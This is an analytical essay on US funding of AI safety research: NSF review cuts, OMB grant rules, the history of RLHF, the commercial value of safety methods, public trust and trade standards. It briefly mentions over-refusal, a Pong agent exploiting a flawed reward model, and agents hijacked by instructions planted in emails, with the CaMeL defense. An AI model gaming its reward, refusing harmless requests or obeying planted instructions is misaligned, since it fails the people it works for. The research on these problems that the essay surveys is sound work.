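Peer review is slow by the standards of AI. Applicants to the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had three months to write a proposal, and the NSF aimed to decide within another six. A project could then take up to four years. NeurIPS typically takes about four more months to judge a paper. By comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5 eight months after GPT-5's release.

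Review delays matter less for papers than for grants. AI researchers usually post a preprint, a version that nobody has formally reviewed, as soon as they finish, so other people can use the result immediately. A researcher waiting for a grant may be unable to start. Delay also does less damage to lasting results, such as a proof about when a robot can stop safely, than to tests of a particular chatbot.

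Preprints have a drawback too, because a striking but mistaken result can spread long before anyone checks it. The same can happen with developers' system cards and risk reports, which usually don't go to a journal. METR's published critique of Anthropic's risk report was a useful substitute for peer review because it was specific and came from outside the company, but METR needed Anthropic's cooperation. A public agency could pay for more such reviews, which would take weeks instead of years.

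The House members had a reasonable answer to complaints about delay. They wrote that good tests of AI trustworthiness could take years to develop, and that NIST shouldn't rush the work "at the expense of doing it right". This argument is persuasive for a standard that thousands of firms will use, but less so for a warning about a model already on sale.

### Fewer reviewers at the NSF

In December 2025 the NSF sped up its grant process by requiring fewer reviews. A proposal now needs at least two reviews instead of the "usual three or more", and one can come from inside the agency, according to an internal memo quoted by Inside Higher Ed (2025). One outside reviewer can therefore be enough (AIP, *The Week of Dec 22, 2025*, 2025). Review panels became optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. The NSF also stopped requiring outside review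 for conferences and workshops that cost up to $200,000.

The NSF was short-staffed and had a backlog from the government shutdown. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the agency had 65 percent of the staff it had a year earlier, mostly because of voluntary resignations. The NSF says its changes to merit review reduce the burden on reviewers and let it respond faster while keeping the review rigorous.

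Fewer reviews make the result noisier. If reviewers' scores for the same proposal typically differ from the average by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the mean of three scores has a standard error of 0.46 (0.8 / √3). With two scores it is 0.57, and with one it is 0.8. The extra noise hardly matters for proposals that are clearly good or clearly hopeless. It matters most near the cutoff, where the evidence suggests that three reviewers weren't very reliable either.

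The bigger change is probably that program officers now have more power. A good officer may spot an unusual idea that a panel would reject as too risky. But AI safety is a small field with sharp disagreements, such as over whether catastrophic risks deserve attention at all, and one official's view could now decide more of what the NSF supports.

### Political sign-off

On May 29, 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) proposed new rules for federal grants to carry out an executive order on oversight of grantmaking. The rules would add a political review to the scientific one. Senior appointees would review discretionary awards before agencies issued them, and each award would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). Agencies could also cancel active grants when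 their priorities changed, and the rules would limit funding for publication fees and international collaboration, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026).

The stated aims of OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) are to prevent waste, keep grants consistent with law and policy, and hold recipients accountable. A law firm's summary, *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Federal Assistance Regulations*, also lists reducing the burden on recipients, a goal the critics seldom mention. In July the administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that the administration also hoped to direct more science funding toward "grand challenges", FedScoop reported.

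A respectable democratic argument for this is that voters elect a president to set priorities, while scientists have an interest in funding more work like their own. House members made a similar complaint about AI safety researchers in their 2023 letter. Congress and the White House already choose broad topics, and the NSF chose one when it created the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program.

Opponents object to political officials choosing individual projects. AIBS, an association of biological science organizations, warns in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that appointees could override independent reviewers, and says OMB conceded that it couldn't quantify the costs. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that the rule would politicize both who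 gets a grant and who loses one. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports that the proposal drew almost half a million responses and threats of lawsuits.

If reviewers can't reliably rank the strongest proposals, letting appointees choose among them might do little harm to quality. But studies of peer review give no reason to think that appointees would choose better, and requiring their approval would add time to a slow process. The power to cancel grants seems more harmful. Every four-year project spans a presidential election, so before admitting a graduate student to work on one, a professor would have to consider whether the next administration will still support the topic.

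AI safety researchers might do well under the current administration's priorities, since its AI Action Plan called for work on interpretability and robustness. But they would be wise to describe their projects as security research, because the administration removed "safety" from the name of NIST's institute, and a reviewer checking for political fit may read little more than the title and abstract.

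Whether political review has already begun at the NSF is disputed. Kratsios testified that political officials in the White House science office had not reviewed NSF grant approvals. In an August letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accused him of apparently misleading the committee about where the agency's money was going. On September 1 the NSF published a new scientific integrity policy that omits the old policy's ban on "political interference or inappropriate influence on scientific activities". The American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Removal of Language Prohibiting Political Interference in NSF Grants* (2026) calls on the NSF to restore the ban.

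The NSF has since moved partly away from OMB's proposal. It had drafted grant guidance that matched the proposal, but it dropped those parts in October after more than 3,000 comments. The revised guidance reaffirms merit review, sends funding recommendations to a senior scientist, and allows grantees to pay for publication. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, welcomed the changes but noted that existing federal rules already let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, if the grant's terms say so. Deleting the phrase from the NSF's guidance doesn't remove that power.

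Congress has blocked OMB from finishing its rule, but only through December 11, 2026. The temporary spending law that President Trump signed on September 2 includes the block, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal to scientists before that deadline, warns that none of the funding bills then under discussion would extend the block. An ordinary budget extension could therefore keep funding the NSF while allowing OMB to change who approves NSF grants.

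## From safety research to commercial AI products

The best-known safety method in commercial AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed its modern form partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals, and it later helped make ChatGPT a success. RLHF is good evidence that safety research can lead to better products, but weaker evidence for federal safety grants, because private laboratories did the decisive work and the federal money that contributed to it funded general research on how machines learn.

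### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually does more of whatever earns the most reward. This works for a video game, where the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula that scores how good an answer to a legal question is.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by having people watch pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and pick the better clip in each pair. The program learned to predict their choices and used its predictions as the reward. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

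OpenAI later applied the idea to GPT-3, its large language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer.
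3. The language model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 82 percent. Training penalizes the reward model by −log of the probability it assigned to the person's actual choice. That penalty is 0.2 if the person chose A and 1.7 if the person chose B, so surprising choices change the scores most.

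A model can also exploit mistakes in the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys.

### The InstructGPT result

OpenAI called the retrained models InstructGPT. Its contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) over those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. They preferred it 73 percent of the time to a model trained only to imitate written answers, so training on the comparisons also helped.

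The improvement took little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 needed for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does a quadrillion calculations a second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' uses, spending more on alignment was then more cost-effective than training a larger model. This is unusually direct evidence that a safety method made AI development more efficient.

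The safety results were more mixed. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction. When prompted to write toxic text, it produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

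The comparison with GPT-3 somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text from the internet, not to follow instructions. Other groups were already training models to follow instructions without human rankings. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to OpenAI's versions of two such models, FLAN and T0, so the safety researchers had found a better method. But companies wanted chatbots that followed instructions anyway, and someone would probably have developed some version of this training fairly soon.

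In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's enormous success. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. A newer part rewards models for answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems, so it doesn't depend on human preferences.

### Who paid for RLHF

The acknowledgments in research papers show some of the funding behind RLHF, and papers on the training algorithm are one place to look. A model that changes too much in one training step can suddenly get worse. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), by John Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley, limits how much the model can change in each step, and Christiano and colleagues used this method for their simulated robots. Schulman and others at OpenAI then wrote *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*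 (2017), which describes a method that keeps this stability but takes much less programming. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT.

| Work | Contribution | Support |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, University of Texas, 2009 | People train a program by pressing keys for good and bad moves | NSF fellowship, DARPA |
| Oregon State method, 2012 | A program learns from comparisons of short behaviors | Office of Naval Research |
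| *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, 2015 | Safer training steps | Office of Naval Research, DARPA, Army Research Office |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Human comparisons for much harder tasks | OpenAI, DeepMind |
| *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017 | A simpler training algorithm | OpenAI; no grants acknowledged |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | RLHF for GPT-3 | OpenAI |

The 2017 work on human preferences closely followed the Oregon State method for collecting comparisons, which links Navy money fairly directly to RLHF. TAMER is a more distant precursor, and Christiano and colleagues describe it as dealing with much simpler tasks. Nothing in the acknowledgments suggests that the agencies were paying for AI safety. The military funded much of this work, so an account that covers only the NSF would miss that funding.

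In March 2025, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* attributes Barto's contributions to a series of NSF grants and lists ChatGPT's training with human feedback among the results. NSF's *Reinforcement Learning* traces the agency's support for the underlying mathematics to the 1950s, though it also credits the RAND Corporation with a key method from that time.

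The agency doesn't estimate how much later the field would have developed without its money. In Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), Barto recalls periods when he couldn't get funding because his work was out of fashion. This can be consistent with the agency's account, since funding can vary over a long career.

This history supports long-term funding of general AI research, some of which took about 40 years to reach a mass-market product. A program limited to safety might have rejected much of it. In the 1980s, for example, researchers trained computers to balance a pole on a moving cart, and nobody could have predicted that this work would improve chatbots.

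### Privacy, hostile inputs and proofs

Other safety methods have different funding histories. Differential privacy adds random noise to protect people whose data goes into a statistic or a model. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the maximum factor is about 1.11, so an outsider who sees the result learns very little about whether a particular person was included.

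Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. Dwork and McSherry worked at Microsoft, and the other two at Israeli institutions. Google added a version to Chrome in 2014, and Apple began using one in iPhones in 2016. The growth in NSF privacy spending that the Federation of American Scientists found came mainly around 2020, too late to explain why Google and Apple adopted the method, though the NSF had supported other privacy research earlier.

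NSF money is easier to trace in research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT published an influential defense, acknowledging NSF grants along with fellowships from Google and the Sloan Foundation. For each training image, their method searches for the small change that most confuses the model, then trains the model on the altered image. Two years later Cihang Xie and colleagues, working with Google, adapted this kind of training to make image recognition more accurate on ordinary photos. In this case federally funded robustness research helped a company build a better model, but the gain was less than one percentage point on ImageNet for one of Google's large models.

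Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program always meets a requirement, could also help bring AI products to market. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford, with support from the Federal Aviation Administration and Intel, proved properties of a prototype system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. Its neural networks took up about 3 megabytes and replaced tables of more than 2 gigabytes. An aircraft maker can use the smaller program only if regulators trust it, so a proof could make a cheaper product acceptable. Because the system was a prototype, the work isn't evidence that verification has led to sales.

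More recent work on interpretability may also have commercial uses. Lambert's chapter on model character and products covers persona vectors, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that developers could use these patterns to find training data likely to make a model more flattering. That would be useful to chatbot companies, but the research came from a program run by Anthropic, not from a federal grant.

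There may be many more cases with federal support. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) marks 11 of 21 federal agencies as doing some work on AI safety and security. But tracing each project from grant to product would take a long time.

### When safety costs performance

Safety methods can also make a product worse. On a standard set of small images, Madry and colleagues' defense raised accuracy under a strong attack from about 4 to 46 percent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from about 95 to 87 percent. A company whose customers rarely face such attacks might reasonably leave the defense out.

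AI researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. After training on human feedback, GPT-3 did worse on several public reading comprehension tests and at translating French into English. OpenAI removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in, though the model still lagged on some tests. Lambert also discusses over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because its training made it too cautious.

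Protecting AI agents from instructions that attackers plant in emails or web pages involves a similar tradeoff. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a defense called CaMeL. One model plans the task using only the user's request, while another reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. Separate rules limit where the data can go. In a standard test, an agent completed 77 percent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it.

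The seven-point loss doesn't necessarily make the agent less valuable. A bank might refuse to use an agent that any email could hijack, however well it performed otherwise. It would then have to choose between a protected agent that completes 77 percent of its tasks and no agent at all. Someone using an agent to sort recipes would probably prefer the unprotected one. Performance tests alone therefore can't show whether a safety measure helps sales, because that also depends on the customer.

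### Safety scores that rise with ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safer models are also more capable, as one might expect if safety research often improves products. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as math, medicine and everyday reasoning. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that best separates the models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 tests.

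Next they ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank the same on both measures except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90 percent. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low.

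| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability, percent |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −50 |
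| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88 |

A negative number means that more capable models did worse on safety. Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of safety benchmarks closely track general ability. Companies could therefore present gains in general ability as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

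The choice of scoring method can make a model look safer only because it is more accurate. Suppose model A gives every answer with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, while model B gives every answer with 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.24, and lower is better, so A looks safer. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20 percent for a measure that isolates calibration.

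The study covered 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier. With a sample that small, a correlation must be stronger than about 39 percent, positive or negative, to be clearly different from zero, so the jailbreak result could be chance. Many of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, which helped create some of the benchmarks that did well, including WMDP, although one of the researchers also helped create ETHICS, which did badly.

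The correlations also compare whole models, not safety methods. A larger model may score higher on both math and TruthfulQA without any safety research. The high correlations therefore suggest that developers would achieve some goals people call safety anyway, by building better models. They don't show that safety grants improve products.

### Research that sells and research that doesn't

It is hard for one grant to both make AI safer and speed up innovation, as some supporters want. Suppose the NSF can fund research on either making chatbots invent fewer facts or detecting whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability. Chatbot companies already want fewer invented facts, so a grant for that may only replace private spending. They have less reason to develop the detector because few customers would pay extra for it, but for the same reason it would do less for sales.

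*Innovation Lightbulb*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that public research encourages private research instead of replacing it. It names interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as fields that support long-term growth but offer limited short-term returns to any one company. That describes some projects well, but Google and Apple adopted differential privacy within about ten years of its invention, and large AI companies have obvious reasons to pay for cybersecurity, so privacy and cybersecurity research can't depend entirely on public money.

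Some research avoids the problem because its commercial value is large but arrives late or spreads across many firms. A company could hardly have charged for the Berkeley training algorithm in 2015, for example, but OpenAI had built a simpler version within two years and was using that version to train language models within seven. Publicly funded work on securing agents might have similar effects if many companies can use the result. However, a funder would have to pick such projects without knowing which ones will prove commercially valuable, and the Berkeley algorithm wasn't a safety project.

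Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to concentrate on properties that don't improve as models get bigger, and to report how closely scores on each new benchmark track models' overall ability. Following this advice would help funders avoid paying for ordinary AI development labeled as safety research, which is a real risk because researchers can win grants by describing their work that way. But it would also steer money away from the improvements that customers most obviously want, and so weaken the case that safety funding promotes innovation.

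### Faster progress on dangerous abilities

Some people in AI safety see commercial spillovers as a reason for caution. A method that makes a model more useful to a chemist may also make it more useful to someone planning an attack. InstructGPT had this drawback on a small scale, since it followed requests for toxic text better than GPT-3 did. RLHF also helped make ChatGPT popular, which drew money and competitors into AI. If safety research speeds up AI in general, researchers have less time to solve the problems that come with more powerful systems.

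Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human preferences, replied to such criticism in a 2023 essay. He argued that researchers needed to try simple methods like RLHF before they could study harder alignment problems, and that holding the technique back would mostly have delayed progress and made later advances more sudden. Ouyang and colleagues give another reason to want safety methods that also help customers, which is that if a safety method makes a model worse, developers have an incentive to use a more capable model without the method.

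That argument is persuasive about adoption, since a safeguard does nothing if companies leave it out, but it doesn't show that the overall risk falls. A model can become more truthful and more helpful to a weapon maker at the same time, as the opposite correlations for TruthfulQA and WMDP suggest. For a federal funder, a defense against hijacked agents seems a better investment than a general method for making models more capable, because it can open new markets without teaching the model anything about weapons. But a secure agent would also let companies hand over more work to AI, including work they now keep under human control.

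## Public trust, adoption and foreign markets

In a June 2024 presentation, Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, used a motto to sum up the institute's economic case for its work: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation" (NIST, 2024).

The evidence for each step is weaker than the motto suggests. Certifying an AI system makes people trust it more in some experiments but not in others. Most consumers don't seem to need much trust to use a chatbot, though a hospital or bank has better reasons to wait for independent tests. Firms that use AI more widely tend to do better commercially, but AI may not be the cause.

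### Do labels and audits raise trust?

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable experiments. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system to screen applicants. Half saw a label certifying the system as trustworthy, with an explanation of the label. The label raised trust by a little under one point on a seven-point scale and the intention to use such systems by 1.1 points.

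A later experiment with 846 people, chosen to resemble the British population, found a similar gain in trust. The gain was about as large for a music recommender as for a system that screened job applicants. But people in the comparison group read that their system had not received a label, which may have made it look worse than an ordinary product that doesn't mention certification.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no clear effect. They asked 520 people in Germany how much of an imagined €100,000 inheritance an adviser should invest. One group got an AI adviser with no quality assurance, another got one certified by TÜV, a well-known German testing organization, a third got one that had supposedly been mathematically proved to work correctly, and a fourth got a human.

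| Adviser | Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Average sum invested, euros |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | 51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 54,454 |
| AI, mathematically proved | 3.04 | 56,020 |
| Human | 3.27 | 59,696 |

The differences among the three AI advisers could be due to chance. That doesn't rule out a useful effect on investment, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the proved adviser and the one with no assurance runs from about −€3,200 to €11,900. Participants' trust depended much more on whether they later heard that the investment had made or lost money.

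The two sets of experiments may disagree partly because they described certification differently, and a more honest description may be less persuasive. Tausch and colleagues told people that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which is true of most certificates. In their largest experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI.

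Other results are also mixed. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) found that, among 478 participants, calling car AI "trustworthy" made it seem easier to use and more benevolent but didn't change judgments of specific situations. One possible explanation, described in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), is that labels help most when a system seems moderately trustworthy and do little for systems people already trust or strongly distrust.

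Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. KPMG, an accounting network whose firms sell audits, partly funded the work. About 74 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if an independent third party vouched for it. That was the lowest figure for any of the eight safeguards in the survey. The highest was 86 percent, for the right to keep one's data out of the system.

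Who does the testing may also matter. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), recent polling suggests that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessment, and even to direct government testing. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. NIST isn't a regulator, but many people may not make that distinction.

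NIST's tests are more likely to affect the public through journalists and companies that buy AI than directly, because NIST doesn't label AI products and few consumers will read its technical reports. Accurate tests will also lower trust in some products, as CAISI's reports on DeepSeek presumably did. If customers avoid a model because it is easy to hijack, the testing has worked even though adoption has fallen.

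### Why people use AI they distrust

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them have doubts about it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 66 percent of people used AI at least every few months, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, though the question had changed slightly. Sixteen percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40 percent expected a negative one.

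Young adults use chatbots the most and are the most pessimistic about AI. About 66 percent of Americans under 30 use chatbots, and 48 percent of that age group expect AI to harm society. Among people aged 50 and over, who use chatbots much less, 37 percent expect harm.

In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 percent in 2022 to 67 percent in 2024. Trust in AI fell over the same period, according to IT-Online. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

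Part of the explanation is that these surveys measure several kinds of trust. A person can believe that AI will eliminate jobs and still think it writes decent emails. Gillespie and colleagues found that people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety and security. About half of employees also felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI.

People also need less trust when mistakes are cheap. Suppose a right answer is worth b, a wrong one costs c, and the chance of a right answer is p. Using the AI pays off on average if:

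p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (b + c)

If a good AI-drafted email saves 10 minutes and a bad one wastes 5, the AI is worth using when more than a third of its drafts are good (5 / 15). If a correct drug dose from an AI saves a nurse 10 minutes but a wrong one does harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes of work, the AI has to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. A test showing that a model is right 99.95 percent of the time instead of 99 percent could change a hospital's decision to use it, but it wouldn't matter to someone writing emails.

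Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 45 percent of non-users cited doubts about accuracy as a major reason, and 54 percent cited concerns about their personal information. Those who cited accuracy make up about 23 percent of all American adults, which is many potential customers. But 60 percent of non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason, so better test results would probably persuade only some non-users to start.

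Distrust matters even less at work. Of the employees who never use AI there, 58 percent told Gillespie and colleagues that it wasn't useful or necessary for their job, and only 12 percent said they didn't trust it. In the United States and several other rich countries, 15 to 20 percent cited distrust. Employees who trusted AI more did use it more often, with a correlation of 0.46. Trust may lead to use, but people may also come to trust a tool after it has worked for them.

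### Hospitals, banks and government agencies

Businesses have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that about 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, based on a Census Bureau survey answered by about 117,000 businesses, roughly 10 percent of those asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. The gap exists partly because larger firms use AI more and employ more people, and partly because some employees use it without any formal decision by their employer.

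The Census figures are hard to compare with older ones because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI use in "producing goods or services" and now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Reported use almost doubled between the two versions, according to TechInformed.

Lack of trust is probably not the main obstacle to adopting AI for most firms. In a survey by the North Carolina Department of Commerce, 63 percent of businesses with no plans to use AI said it didn't apply to their work. About 22 percent mentioned privacy or security, and 7 percent mentioned cost. Finance is heavily regulated and handles sensitive data, yet Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use at 33.9 percent of firms in finance and insurance, compared with 19.8 percent nationally.

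These surveys record only whether a firm uses AI, so a bank that uses it to write advertisements counts the same as one that uses it to approve loans. Independent tests should matter more for approving loans. *AI Governance through Markets*, a 2025 paper, argues that AI audits help buyers by verifying sellers' claims about their products.

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain why such information can increase sales. Suppose half of the AI tools for reading X-rays are worth $100,000 to a hospital and the other half only $20,000. If the hospital can't tell them apart, it will pay at most $60,000, the average. A company whose good tool costs $70,000 to supply then can't sell it, although a sale would have benefited both sides. A credible test would let the hospital pay more for the good tool and avoid the bad one.

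This benefit depends on how much buyers would know anyway. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews many AI tools for reading medical images, and the Federal Reserve told banks in 2011 to check the models they use, including those they buy. A hospital can also try a tool on its own past cases. NIST could help most where no regulator reviews a product and buyers can't easily test it, as with the security of general-purpose AI agents.

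Federal purchasing is a case where assurance opens a market. Under the FedRAMP program, a cloud service generally has to pass a security assessment before federal agencies can use it. The assessment draws on security controls that NIST wrote, and other agencies can reuse the results. However, companies take the assessment because the government requires it, so FedRAMP isn't evidence that a voluntary test would increase sales.

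### More sales or more innovation?

The motto's last step, from adoption to innovation, has the least direct evidence. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a robust correlation between how widely a firm uses AI and how well it does commercially. AI may have improved firms' performance, but successful firms can also afford to experiment more with new technology.

Much of firms' AI use is also fairly routine. Among firms that used AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, the most common business function, and 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions. Two-thirds used it only to help workers with existing tasks, which can make a firm more productive without the firm inventing anything.

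Wider adoption could still speed up innovation among AI companies, which can spend the extra revenue on research and learn from customers' complaints. A company that spent a fifth of an additional $100 million in sales on research would add $20 million to its research budget. But if a favorable test result only moved those customers from another American company, that company would lose the same revenue and might cut its own research. The effect on the country would then depend on whether the customers had moved to the better product.

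### The comparison with aviation, cars and medicines

Supporters also point to older industries. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, his June 2023 testimony to the House Science Committee, RAND head Jason Matheny said that safety had set early American aviation, cars and medicines apart (Matheny, 2023). He argued that the government made these products safer by helping to set standards and run tests, and that American companies then came to lead the market because consumers trusted them. He gave no evidence for this history in the testimony.

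Aviation is the historical example that best fits this argument. Early airline passengers had good reason to be afraid, and industry leaders lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying would not succeed commercially without federal safety rules. But the act let the government license pilots and certify aircraft, which is much more than publishing test results. The industry also benefited from airmail contracts, military orders and government research on aircraft design, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from safety.

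National safety standards can't explain how American carmakers came to lead the world market. They already dominated it in the 1920s, and Congress didn't pass the law that created the standards until 1966. Japan overtook the United States as the largest carmaker in 1980, though the standards didn't necessarily cause that decline.

Drug regulation shows that safety rules can have drawbacks as well as benefits. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962 Congress also required proof that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Other economists have questioned how much of this fall the law caused, and some of the drugs that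 were never introduced would have been useless. Public confidence in American medicines may well have grown, but innovation appears to have slowed for a time.

All three industries had binding rules, and people harmed by their products could sue, so their history can't show what measurement achieved by itself. It is better evidence for combining testing with legal requirements and liability, which is more than most supporters of NIST funding are asking for.

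Matheny also warned that a major AI accident could cause the United States to lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. The worry is reasonable, and preventing one such accident could be worth far more than NIST's AI budget. But testing makes accidents less likely without ruling them out, and American nuclear plants were already under strict federal regulation when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Orders for new plants had collapsed before the accident, which suggests that public fear isn't the only thing that can stop a technology.

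### Standards and exports

The export argument depends less on public opinion. Suppose an American company wants to sell an AI system in three countries that each require a different $500,000 safety test, for a total of $1.5 million. If all three accepted one international test, the company would save $1 million and could enter the markets sooner.

A company gains more from a common test that resembles what it already does, because its competitors then have to adapt. International standards also influence law, since World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

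Economists have found that common standards usually go with more trade:

- Peter Swann, Paul Temple and Mark Shurmer reported in 1996 that British industries with more national standards had higher exports, but also higher imports.
- Johannes Moenius found in 2004 that countries traded more with each other in industries where they shared more standards. An importing country's own standards went with more trade in manufactured goods but less in products such as food.
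- Julia Schmidt and Walter Steingress estimated in 2022 that harmonizing standards accounted for up to 13 percent of the growth in global trade over the period they studied.

Some of this could be reverse causation, since countries have more reason to agree on standards for goods they already trade heavily. The studies also mostly cover physical goods. A customer abroad can start using an American chatbot in minutes, so a common standard may remove fewer costs.

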